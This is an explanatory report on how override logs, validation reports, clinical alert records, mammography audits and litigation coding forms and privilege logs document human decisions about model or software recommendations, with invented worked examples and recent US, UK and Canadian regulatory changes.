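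A contributor to American Banker points out that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, and argues that such controls were designed to confirm decisions rather than challenge them. Validation can also confirm a model without challenging it, because a validator who repeats the developers' tests on the same data will get the same results.

### Overrides and the reasons given to refused applicants

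Once a model is in use, loan officers review its output one applicant at a time and sometimes override it. An officer who accepts an applicant the model would refuse makes a low-side override, while refusing one it would accept is a high-side override. The override log normally holds the score, the decision, a reason code, and the names of the officer and of whoever approved the exception.

The 2011 guidance called for banks to analyse these overrides as part of monitoring. It described frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently gave better results than the model, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding.

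Suppose officers at a bank accept 200 applicants whom the model would reject. The model predicts that 6% of them, or 12, will default, but only 5 do. If the model is right, the chance of five or fewer defaults is about 2%, so the officers may be using information that the model lacks. If the reason code for most of these decisions is "large savings with the bank", the developers should probably test savings as an input. If 15 applicants had defaulted instead, the bank would have no reason, based on the log, to trust the officers' judgement over the model's predictions.

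The same test does not work for high-side overrides, in which an officer refuses an applicant who passed, because nobody finds out whether that applicant would have repaid. The bank can still compare how often different officers and branches make these refusals, and check whether some groups of applicants are refused this way more often than others.

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses a consumer's application, it must include the specific principal reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

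The official commentary on the regulation describes ways to find the reasons when a scoring model makes the decision. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Here is an invented case with a pass mark of 125:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of paying on time | 20 | 45 | 25 |
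| Debts compared with income | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Time in present job | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 22 | None |
| Total | 93 | 129 | 36 |

The letter would give the payment record and the level of debt as the main reasons. The lender does not have to explain how each factor lowered the score, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

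This method fails for a high-side override, because the applicant passed the score cutoff. The letter must then give the officer's reasons for the denial, and the override log is the natural place to find them. If the log records only "other" or "management discretion", the bank has nothing specific to put in the letter. Adverse action notices are a rare case of output review where a binding rule requires the organisation to give reasons to the person affected. No comparable rule applies to validation reports.

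### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in June 2017. The American Banker contributor traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that underestimated how badly markets could fall together. Under SR 11-7, regulators asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and review each model at least once a year.

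Its successor, SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13, still covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and governance, and also discusses models bought from vendors. A validator could write much the same report under either text. The two differ more in which models and banks they apply to.

The 2011 definition of a model covered almost any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates. According to the OCC, a model must now be "complex", and the definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't use such theory. The default model in the example still qualifies, but a fixed rule that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income does not, even though it may turn away more people than the model does.

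The agencies also expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the guidance generally does not apply to models at smaller banks unless the bank has significant exposure to model risk. A small bank that bases most of its lending on one complicated model could still be covered.

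The FDIC promises that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism, while the OCC's version of the promise omits "alone". The word probably makes little practical difference, because either agency can still act against an unsafe practice or a breach of law. But a bank that reads only the OCC's sentence might overestimate its protection.

This promise also had a precedent in rules the agencies adopted in 2021, under which examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The American Banker contributor argues that SR 11-7 nevertheless carried "full supervisory expectation", and cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That conclusion supports the argument less than the contributor suggests, because the Act defines rules broadly so that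 agencies report them to Congress, and a document can be a rule for that purpose without binding any bank.

The OCC also rescinded several related documents in April, including its handbook on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. A validation template that cites any of these needs updating.

### Generative AI and the examiners' guides

The agencies said they left generative and agentic AI out of the April guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They promised to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have. Newsroom America and Reuters reported on the OCC's framework in November without mentioning a request, but this is only weak evidence that none was issued, since neither report was about the request.

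That framework, OCC Bulletin 2026-54, has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its guiding principle is that controls should depend on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

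The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, according to Morrison Foerster. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A bank may choose between them based on the possible harm, how easily it could undo a mistake, and the number of outputs. For example, a loan officer can read ten draft refusal letters a day before they go out, but staff can't individually approve a million fraud checks.

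The component on permitted use gives the fullest list of what to document. Before launch and after a material change, a bank may record what a system should and should not do, who can use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. This list would make a good first page for a validation report on generative AI. The component on documentation and auditability is part of the assurance pillar, which concerns evidence that controls keep working.

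The component on internal audit and independent challenge belongs to the same pillar. Elsewhere the OCC suggests that higher-stakes uses may warrant more independent validation. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to how often a model changes, how much its answers vary and how far the bank relies on a vendor. This flexibility is realistic, because a vendor might replace a model after two months, before a three-month validation is finished. But banks could also use it to excuse weaker checks. Frequent changes are a reason to test more often, and they don't make developers' judgments of their own work more reliable.

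Almost everything in the framework is something that a bank "may" do. Schroeder (2026) reported in the Reuters article *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, so they might treat the framework as a set of expectations anyway.

Earlier, on 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, had released a guide for state examiners who assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The guide gives their examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. It also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap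 Persists* (2026).

The guide may matter most to small banks, many of which are far below the $30 billion mark in the federal guidance. Banks tend to keep the documents that an examiner may request. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and giving firms "more concrete expectations" for documenting its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

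### The United Kingdom and Canada

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. The statement took effect a year later and applies to UK banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs or outputs, so it can cover a system that writes text. The regulator also expects banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. The American definition of a model leaves out such methods.

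Independent validation is one of the five principles in SS1/23. Under SS1/23, each bank should also make a named senior manager responsible for overall model risk. If a high finding stays open for three years at a British bank, the regulator can ask that manager about it.

Canada's banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods. Banks are to match the depth of validation to a model's risk, so a bank will not have to validate a tool that summarises meetings as thoroughly as one that sets loan prices.

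| Document | Whom it is for | Generative AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded | No enforceable standards |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | OCC examiners | Main subject | Sets no expectations for banks |
| State examiner guide | State examiners | Included | A resource for examinations |
| SS1/23 | UK banks that use their own capital models | Can fall within the definition | Supervisory expectations since May 2024 |
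| E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers in Canada | Definition includes AI methods | Supervisory expectations from May 2027 |

The British and Canadian documents set out what supervisors expect of banks, though they are not statutes either. The OCC says its November framework does not set such expectations. A bank that operates in all three countries may find it simplest to write one report to the strictest standard.

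### Relief from box-ticking or loss of a standard

An American Banker contributor reports that the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the April change because it would leave room for responsible innovation. The contributor worries about the change but accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to large language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects. Annual reviews were also a problem for ordinary models, because a validator who has to produce the same report on a stable, minor model every year has less time for the one that is losing money on website applicants.

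Other federal policy has moved in the same direction. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). In August, the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). An examiner who follows that instruction is unlikely to spend long on a thin validation report for a minor model.

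Critics object more to the lack of a new standard than to the removal of the old one. The American Banker contributor thinks the OCC was right to drop a framework that did not fit generative AI, but wrong to leave nothing in its place. The November framework, released later, answers part of this complaint because it sets out what examiners may ask, but not what would count as a good answer. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' hands-off approach to agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks, though that request is about AI-enabled threats in general rather than validation.

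Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely.

The change matters most to validators when a manager resists a finding. Under SR 11-7, a validator who wanted to restrict a profitable model could warn that examiners would ask why the bank had not done so. Under the new guidance, the validator has to persuade the manager with evidence or the bank's own policy. In the website example, the evidence is strong enough because the loans lose money. Persuading the manager would be much harder if the loans were still profitable but the model treated some applicants badly.

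A bank can restore some of that influence itself. Its board can adopt a policy, binding whatever the regulators do, under which a high finding automatically restricts the model and only a named executive outside the lending business can lift the restriction. Banks that already took validation seriously will probably adopt such a policy, but those that validated models only to satisfy examiners probably won't. Loan losses won't settle the argument for some time, because the guidance is less than eight months old and a bad loan can take a year or more to default.

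## Recording what a clinician did with a recommendation

Overriding a drug warning is much like overriding a credit model, but clinicians do it many more times a day than loan officers and have less time for each decision. A record of the decision is of little use if the clinician could not see why the software made its recommendation. American regulators have written a good deal about what the software should show, but very little about what the clinician should record.

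### The four criteria for unregulated software

The FDA leaves decision-support software unregulated only if it meets all four criteria that Congress set in 2016 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The examples in the table come from the FDA's January 2026 guidance.

| Criterion | Software that can meet it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Uses a single blood glucose result | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
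| It displays or analyses medical information | Matches a patient's diagnosis to a clinical guideline | Relies on data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| It supports a health professional's decision | Ranks treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Gives recommendations to patients, or replaces the professional's judgement |
| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Lists options for kidney failure and the guideline behind them | Supports an urgent decision |

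The stroke software ContaCT is a device because it analyses medical images (CT scans), and so is AI that analyses mammograms. Software that uses only a radiologist's written report can still qualify for the exclusion.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected unregulated software to offer a list of options. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how a developer should establish that only one is appropriate, or how newer AI products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria.

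The requirement for independent review is the most relevant to a review form. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, on what data and with what results. For each patient, the software should point out any missing or unexpected information. A doctor who receives a recommendation for an antibiotic might therefore see which guideline the software followed, that it checked the patient's allergies, and that it lacked a recent kidney test result. Developers can choose another approach if it also lets the doctor review the basis for the recommendation.

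The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. For example, software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from device regulation if it predicts a patient's long-term risk, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA also expects automation bias to get worse under time pressure. It distinguishes errors of commission, when a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, when a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared.

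In 2022, the FDA had put the restriction on urgent decisions under a different criterion, the one about supporting a professional's decision. Covington says that moving it leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". National Law Review warns that the term "could encompass many health care contexts". A warning to start sepsis treatment within the hour would be very hard to fit within the exclusion, but advice on adjusting blood pressure tablets over the next month would probably fit.

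The criterion applies to the software's design and requires no record of each review, so software would not become a device merely because every doctor in a hospital accepted its recommendations without reading them.

### Source attributes and their removal

A second federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), required developers to disclose more. ONC runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

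Since January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule has required certified software that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will monitor it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that ONC also calls them the "AI model card" requirements.

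ONC has now abolished the model cards, as it had proposed, in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 originally proposed. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer have to apply risk management to their predictive tools under the programme. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and that most of it takes effect on 28 December. The source attributes are therefore still required in early December 2026, but only for a few more weeks.

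According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the change by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for federal nondiscrimination rules. Most public comments on the subject opposed the change. Some people objected that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety.

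That objection is strong. ONC itself had explained in its *DSI Explainer* (2024) that a hospital could let only a select group of users see the source attributes. Low use at the bedside is therefore poor evidence that the information was useless. A purchasing committee might read a model card once, before the hospital buys the tool, and never need to open it during patient care. The argument about the FDA is also weaker than it looks, because many of these tools fall outside device regulation. Hospitals that want the information after 28 December will have to ask for it, and Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts.

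The same ONC criterion also contains a requirement closer to an output review. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), certified software must let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" recommendations, which come from guidelines or research rather than from a predictive model. Designated staff must be able to export the feedback with the recommendation, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This requirement is in a different paragraph from the source attributes and risk management rules that ONC removed, so it may well survive. However, it never covered predictive tools, and it doesn't require clinicians to use the feedback function that developers must provide.

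### An override record, field by field

Hospitals have kept records of overridden drug alerts for years. In an invented example, a doctor prescribes spironolactone to a patient who already takes lisinopril, a combination that can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level.

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Spironolactone with lisinopril: risk of high potassium. Test potassium within a week or choose another drug | Software |
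| User and time | Dr A. Novak, 3 March, 10:42 | Software |
| Action | Kept the order unchanged | Software, from what the doctor does |
| Reason code | Will monitor as recommended | Doctor |
| Free text | Potassium normal today; repeat test booked for 10 March | Doctor |

The doctor has to supply only two of the five entries, and many systems make the last one optional. This makes the form quick to complete, which is essential because a doctor may see it dozens of times in a shift.

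The action field can mislead, even though it seems like the most reliable part because the software fills it in. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a 2022 study, found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later placed the same order again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that looks only at the first click would record these cases as accepted advice, even though the patient received the drug.

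Reason codes are much more useful when someone can check them. A reviewer can check "Patient has already tolerated this combination" against the patient's history, and can check a few weeks later whether a physician who chose "Will monitor as recommended" did so. "Physician approved override" adds nothing to check, since the action field already shows the override.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and why

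Clinicians override most of the alerts that researchers have studied. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Because appropriateness varies so much, a hospital can learn very little about its doctors' judgement from their override rate. A 90% rate could mean that the doctors are careless or that nine in ten alerts are irrelevant.

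Researchers usually judge whether an override was appropriate by reading the patient's records and comparing the decision with criteria they set beforehand. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) used this method on 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care and found 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate. Many of these put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous drug reaction. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the figure may not hold for other clinicians.

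The most common reason code in that study was "will monitor as recommended", which clinicians chose for 218 of the overrides. The researchers looked for evidence of monitoring in 121 cases where they considered the override appropriate and the clinician had promised to monitor. They found it in only 43. If the other 78 are reclassified as inappropriate, the share of appropriate overrides drops from 68% to 52%. Some of those clinicians may have monitored the patient without documenting it, but someone reading the record later could not tell whether they had.

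Clinicians chose "other" for another 98 overrides and wrote an explanation in only 18 cases, so at least 80 of the "other" entries included no reason.

Results were worse for alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) covered three years of prescribing, in which clinicians overrode 3,221 of 4,120 such alerts (78.2%). The researchers examined 289 of the overrides and considered only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily or was fluctuating around the drug's limit, which a doctor might recognise from earlier tests.

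In the same study, 40 prescribers received more than 20 of these alerts each and overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for everyone else. Repetition may have worn down their attention, or they may treat more kidney patients and know which warnings to ignore. The researchers found slightly more appropriate overrides among the clinicians who overrode less often, which fits the first explanation a little better.

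The largest set of records is also the least informative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where users could pick from eleven reasons:

| Entry | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.3% |
| No reason chosen | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
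| Free text | Under 0.5% |

The overrides in the top two rows, 81% of the total, have no clinical reason on file. About two-thirds of the free-text entries were meaningless characters, a clear sign that users weren't paying attention. The hospitals could easily have improved the records by deleting "physician approved override" from the menu, although some users would no doubt have switched to the next easiest option.

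Clinicians normally give a reason only when they reject the software's advice, and this is a larger gap that better reason codes would not close. If the doctor in the example had cancelled the spironolactone, the software would not have prompted for a reason, even if the patient badly needed the drug. An override log can therefore help a hospital find good advice that doctors ignored, but it contains almost nothing about cases where they followed bad advice, which the FDA calls errors of commission.

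### Counting disagreements in a Medicare pilot

It helps to record both the software's recommendation and the final decision in every case, even when they agree. Medicare's six-state WISeR pilot is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether to pay for it. Citing records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

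This figure is valuable, particularly because the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, but it measures only how often the clinicians disagreed with the AI. The clinicians may have been correcting the AI's mistakes, or they may have been too lenient. Finding out who was right would require evidence independent of both the clinicians and the AI.

### Mammography categories and biopsy results

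Breast screening has had such evidence for decades. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and the FDA's regulations, every mammogram report in the United States must include an overall assessment from a fixed list. Most radiologists use the numbered categories of BI-RADS, a reporting system from the American College of Radiology. Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete, usually because the radiologist needs more images. Category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has confirmed.

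The other categories each correspond to a range of probabilities and usually to a next step. A woman in category 1 or 2 returns to routine screening, one in category 3 typically has another scan after six months, and one in category 4 or 5 is normally offered a biopsy. Here are invented results for 10,000 women at one clinic:

| Final category | Expected chance of cancer | Women | Cancer within a year |
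|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2: negative or benign | Close to 0% | 9,700 | 8 |
| 3: probably benign | Up to 2% | 150 | 1 |
| 4: suspicious | 2% to 95% | 138 | 34 |
| 5: highly suggestive of malignancy | At least 95% | 12 | 11 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 54 |

The clinic can now count its false alarms and missed cancers. It gave 150 women a positive result (category 4 or 5), and 45 of them had cancer, so there were 105 false alarms and precision was 30%. It missed the other 9 cancers, so sensitivity was 45 out of 54, or 83%. The clinic can also check whether the cancer rate in each category is in the expected range, much as a bank tests a model's calibration. In category 3, 1 of 150 women had cancer, a rate of 0.7%, which is well below the expected maximum of 2%.

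The FDA's regulations require clinics to follow up positive mammograms, compare biopsy results with what the radiologist reported, and analyse the results at least once a year for the whole clinic and for each radiologist. Since September 2024, the analysis has had to include the share of positive results that proved to be cancer, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and the share of women called back for more images. Radiologists call this last measure the "recall rate", which is different from recall in the sense of sensitivity.

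Missed cancers are harder to count than false alarms. A clinic knows which women it sent for a biopsy, but a woman with a negative mammogram may later be diagnosed at a different hospital. The regulations require the clinic to review her earlier mammograms if it learns of the cancer, but it may never learn of it. The figures for individual radiologists are also unreliable. A radiologist who reads 1,000 screening mammograms a year will encounter only about five cancers, so missing one lowers that year's sensitivity from 100% to 80%.

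Even so, the radiology assessment is a much stronger precedent than the override log. Radiologists complete it for every examination, including the unremarkable ones. Two radiologists may choose different categories for the same images, but the biopsy result doesn't depend on either opinion. A radiologist who picked "benign" every time to save effort would soon have a noticeably high number of missed cancers.

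### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used the same link between reading and diagnosis to test AI. They randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

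The researchers counted the cancers each procedure found, then the "interval cancers" that doctors diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one was due.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

If interval cancers are counted as missed, screening in the AI group detected 338 of 420 cancers, which is its sensitivity. The AI group did not have more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to a January 2026 report on the trial by the medical news site ecancer.

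Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than the standard procedure, and it narrowly did so.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women, but others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. Sensitivity rises in both cases, so the number of interval cancers is a stricter test, because it includes only cancers that came to light after a screening had missed them.

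The trial compared two complete procedures, which is what a health service needs to choose between them. A hospital that wants to know how well its radiologists use the software needs more detail. For each woman, it would have to record the software's score, the radiologist's assessment before and after seeing the score, and the eventual diagnosis. It could then count how often radiologists changed a correct assessment to a wrong one after seeing the score.

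The method is also slow. The women entered the trial in 2021 and 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. A hospital that audits its software this way may have replaced the software by the time the last diagnoses arrive.

### Checking outcomes for other recommendations

Few recommendations can be checked the way a biopsy can check a radiologist's opinion on whether a woman has cancer. The radiologist's opinion does not affect whether she already has it, but a doctor who accepts a drug alert changes the treatment, so nobody finds out what would have happened without the change.

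Overrides are easier to follow up, but only in large numbers. Suppose that dangerously high potassium affects 1% of patients on lisinopril alone and 3% of those who also take spironolactone. Among 1,000 overrides, a hospital would expect about 30 cases instead of 10, and it could detect that difference. Any single patient will most likely have a normal result whether or not the override was wise, so that result is weak evidence about the doctor's decision.

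The hospital can at least check whether the follow-up a doctor promised took place. When a doctor selects "will monitor as recommended", the record system could look for a potassium result ten days later and send a reminder if there isn't one. This would add no time to prescribing, and it would catch the kind of missing follow-up that researchers found in primary care charts.

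## Coding documents for relevance and privilege in litigation

In discovery before a US federal trial, each side can ask the other for material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. The side that holds the documents decides what to hand over. Its opponent does not normally see the rest, so it depends on that side's honesty and competence.

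Review made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, according to a 2012 survey by the research organisation RAND that Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. They also cite a Kansas case in which a collection of 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each.

Reviewers record their decisions on a coding form, usually a panel beside the document on the screen. They complete the form for every document, as radiologists do for every scan. A biopsy can later show whether a radiologist was right, but no similar test can show whether a document was responsive, so one lawyer's opinion can only be checked against another's.

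### One email on the coding form

In an invented lawsuit, a supermarket chain alleges that a manufacturer knowingly sold unreliable freezers. The chain asks for all documents about compressor failures. A reviewer for the manufacturer opens an email that Priya Shah, the head of operations, sent on 4 March 2025 to Lena Ortiz, an engineer, and Daniel Cole, the in-house lawyer.

In the first paragraph, Shah reports that 14 of 200 compressors failed a test and asks Ortiz to order new parts at $38 each. In the second, she asks Cole whether the company must warn existing customers under its standard contract.

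| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Yes, request 7 | Shah reports compressor failures |
| Issue tags | Test results; warnings to customers | Both are disputed in the lawsuit |
| Privilege | Attorney-client, second paragraph only | Shah asks a lawyer for legal advice |
| Confidentiality | Confidential | The price of the parts is commercially sensitive |
| Redaction | Second paragraph | The first is ordinary business |
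| Escalation | To a senior lawyer | Cole also manages supplier contracts |

The reviewer has to judge responsiveness against the document request for the email chain, however damaging the email is to the manufacturer. Issue tags help the manufacturer's own lawyers find the email again when they prepare witnesses. The confidentiality entry limits who on the other side can read the email and how they can use it.

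Privilege is the hardest entry. An email does not become privileged just because a lawyer receives a copy, and Cole is both a lawyer and a manager. If Shah was consulting him as a manager, the company has no basis for withholding the paragraph. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend clear criteria for sending such documents to a senior reviewer, so that reviewers don't have to guess. They report that senior reviewers commonly recheck between 5% and 15% of documents, and more when the original reviewers are inexperienced or the case is complex.

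The supermarket chain will see very little of this form. It will receive the email with one paragraph blacked out and a confidentiality stamp. If the reviewer had wrongly marked it as not responsive, the chain would probably never have learned that the email existed.

### The privilege log entry

The manufacturer does have to account for the missing paragraph. The description that Rule 26(b)(5)(A) requires must let the chain assess the claim without revealing what is protected. The log entry might look like this:

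| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and type | 4 March 2025, email with one paragraph redacted |
| From | Priya Shah, head of operations |
| To | Lena Ortiz, engineer; Daniel Cole, in-house lawyer |
| Privilege claimed | Attorney-client |
| Description | Request to D. Cole for legal advice about obligations under the standard customer contract |

The chain could not assess the privilege claim from a description that read only "legal advice", but "asks whether we must warn customers about the compressors" would reveal the question. The entry as written lets the chain ask whether Cole was acting as a lawyer and why Ortiz needed to see the request. If the two sides can't agree, a judge can read the paragraph in private and decide.

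The person writing this entry knows that an opponent with a strong motive to find fault will read it. A doctor who picks "physician approved override" from a menu has no such reader, which may be one reason so many override records are empty.

The federal rules require the description, not a log, but logs are the main way parties comply, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025). The rule does not prescribe a log's contents, and Berman (2026), in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26*, counts at least five types. A traditional log has an entry for each document, while a categorical log describes documents in groups. A metadata log lists details that software can extract, such as the sender, recipients and date. It is cheap to produce, but for Shah's email it would not explain why the second paragraph is privileged.

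A party that produces its log late, or with too little detail, may lose the privilege. Berman also warns that an opponent can use a log as evidence. If the manufacturer withholds a memo from January 2025 because its lawyers wrote it in preparation for a lawsuit, the chain can argue that the manufacturer expected a lawsuit by January and should have stopped deleting emails then.

### The December 2025 amendments

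Two amendments concerning the duty to describe withheld documents took effect on 1 December 2025. According to the text adopted by the U.S. Supreme Court (2025), Rule 26(f) now requires the parties' discovery plan to state their views on when and how they will comply with that duty, and Rule 16(b) allows the judge to include the timing and method in a scheduling order. The amendments leave the duty itself unchanged. They also apply to lawsuits already under way on that date, where just and practicable.

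The main effect is that the parties now have to start arguments about logs at the beginning of discovery. These arguments used to come towards the end, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The committee note, which Berman quotes, encourages "rolling" production of documents and descriptions so that a judge can settle disputes early. In the freezer case, a ruling in the second month on whether Cole was acting as a lawyer could decide hundreds of later entries. If the manufacturer delivered its whole log in the last week, it might have to review all those emails again after the same ruling.

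The committee rejected a single method for all cases and wanted to give parties "maximum flexibility." A group of authors and the chip company Cerebras Systems used that flexibility in a California copyright lawsuit. Twigger recounts in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that the two sides agreed to keep logs in Excel, set a 45-day deadline, and leave out messages between a party and its outside lawyers sent after the lawsuit began.

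The amended rules also encourage agreements under Federal Rule of Evidence 502 that preserve privilege when a party hands over a privileged document by mistake. The opponent must normally return the document but will still know whatever it has read.

### The signature under Rule 26(g)

By signing the manufacturer's response to the chain's request, the lawyer certifies under Rule 26(g) that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the response complies with the rules, has no improper purpose, and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome for a case of this kind.

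The lawyer does not certify that the manufacturer has handed over every responsive document. The words "complete and correct" in Rule 26(g) apply to the initial disclosures that each side must make without being asked. Ahmadia and colleagues quote a New York judge who wrote of large productions that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process."

If a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both. A lawyer defending the signature will need the coding records, the instructions to reviewers and the results of any rechecking to show that the inquiry was reasonable.

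### From search terms to written instructions

When people read every document, a court could understand the process without much explanation. As lawyers began using software to make the first decision about each document, they had to record how the software made it.

| First decision | Main things to record besides the coding |
|---|---|
| A person reads each document | Instructions to reviewers; results of rechecking |
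| Keyword search | Search terms; number of hits; a sample of documents without a hit |
| Trained classifier | Training documents; cut-off score; test results |
| Language model with written instructions | Every version of the instructions; model version; the model's explanations; test results |

Keyword search is easy to explain, but it can easily miss relevant documents. A search for "compressor" would find Shah's email but miss a shop manager's complaint that the freezer "keeps going warm".

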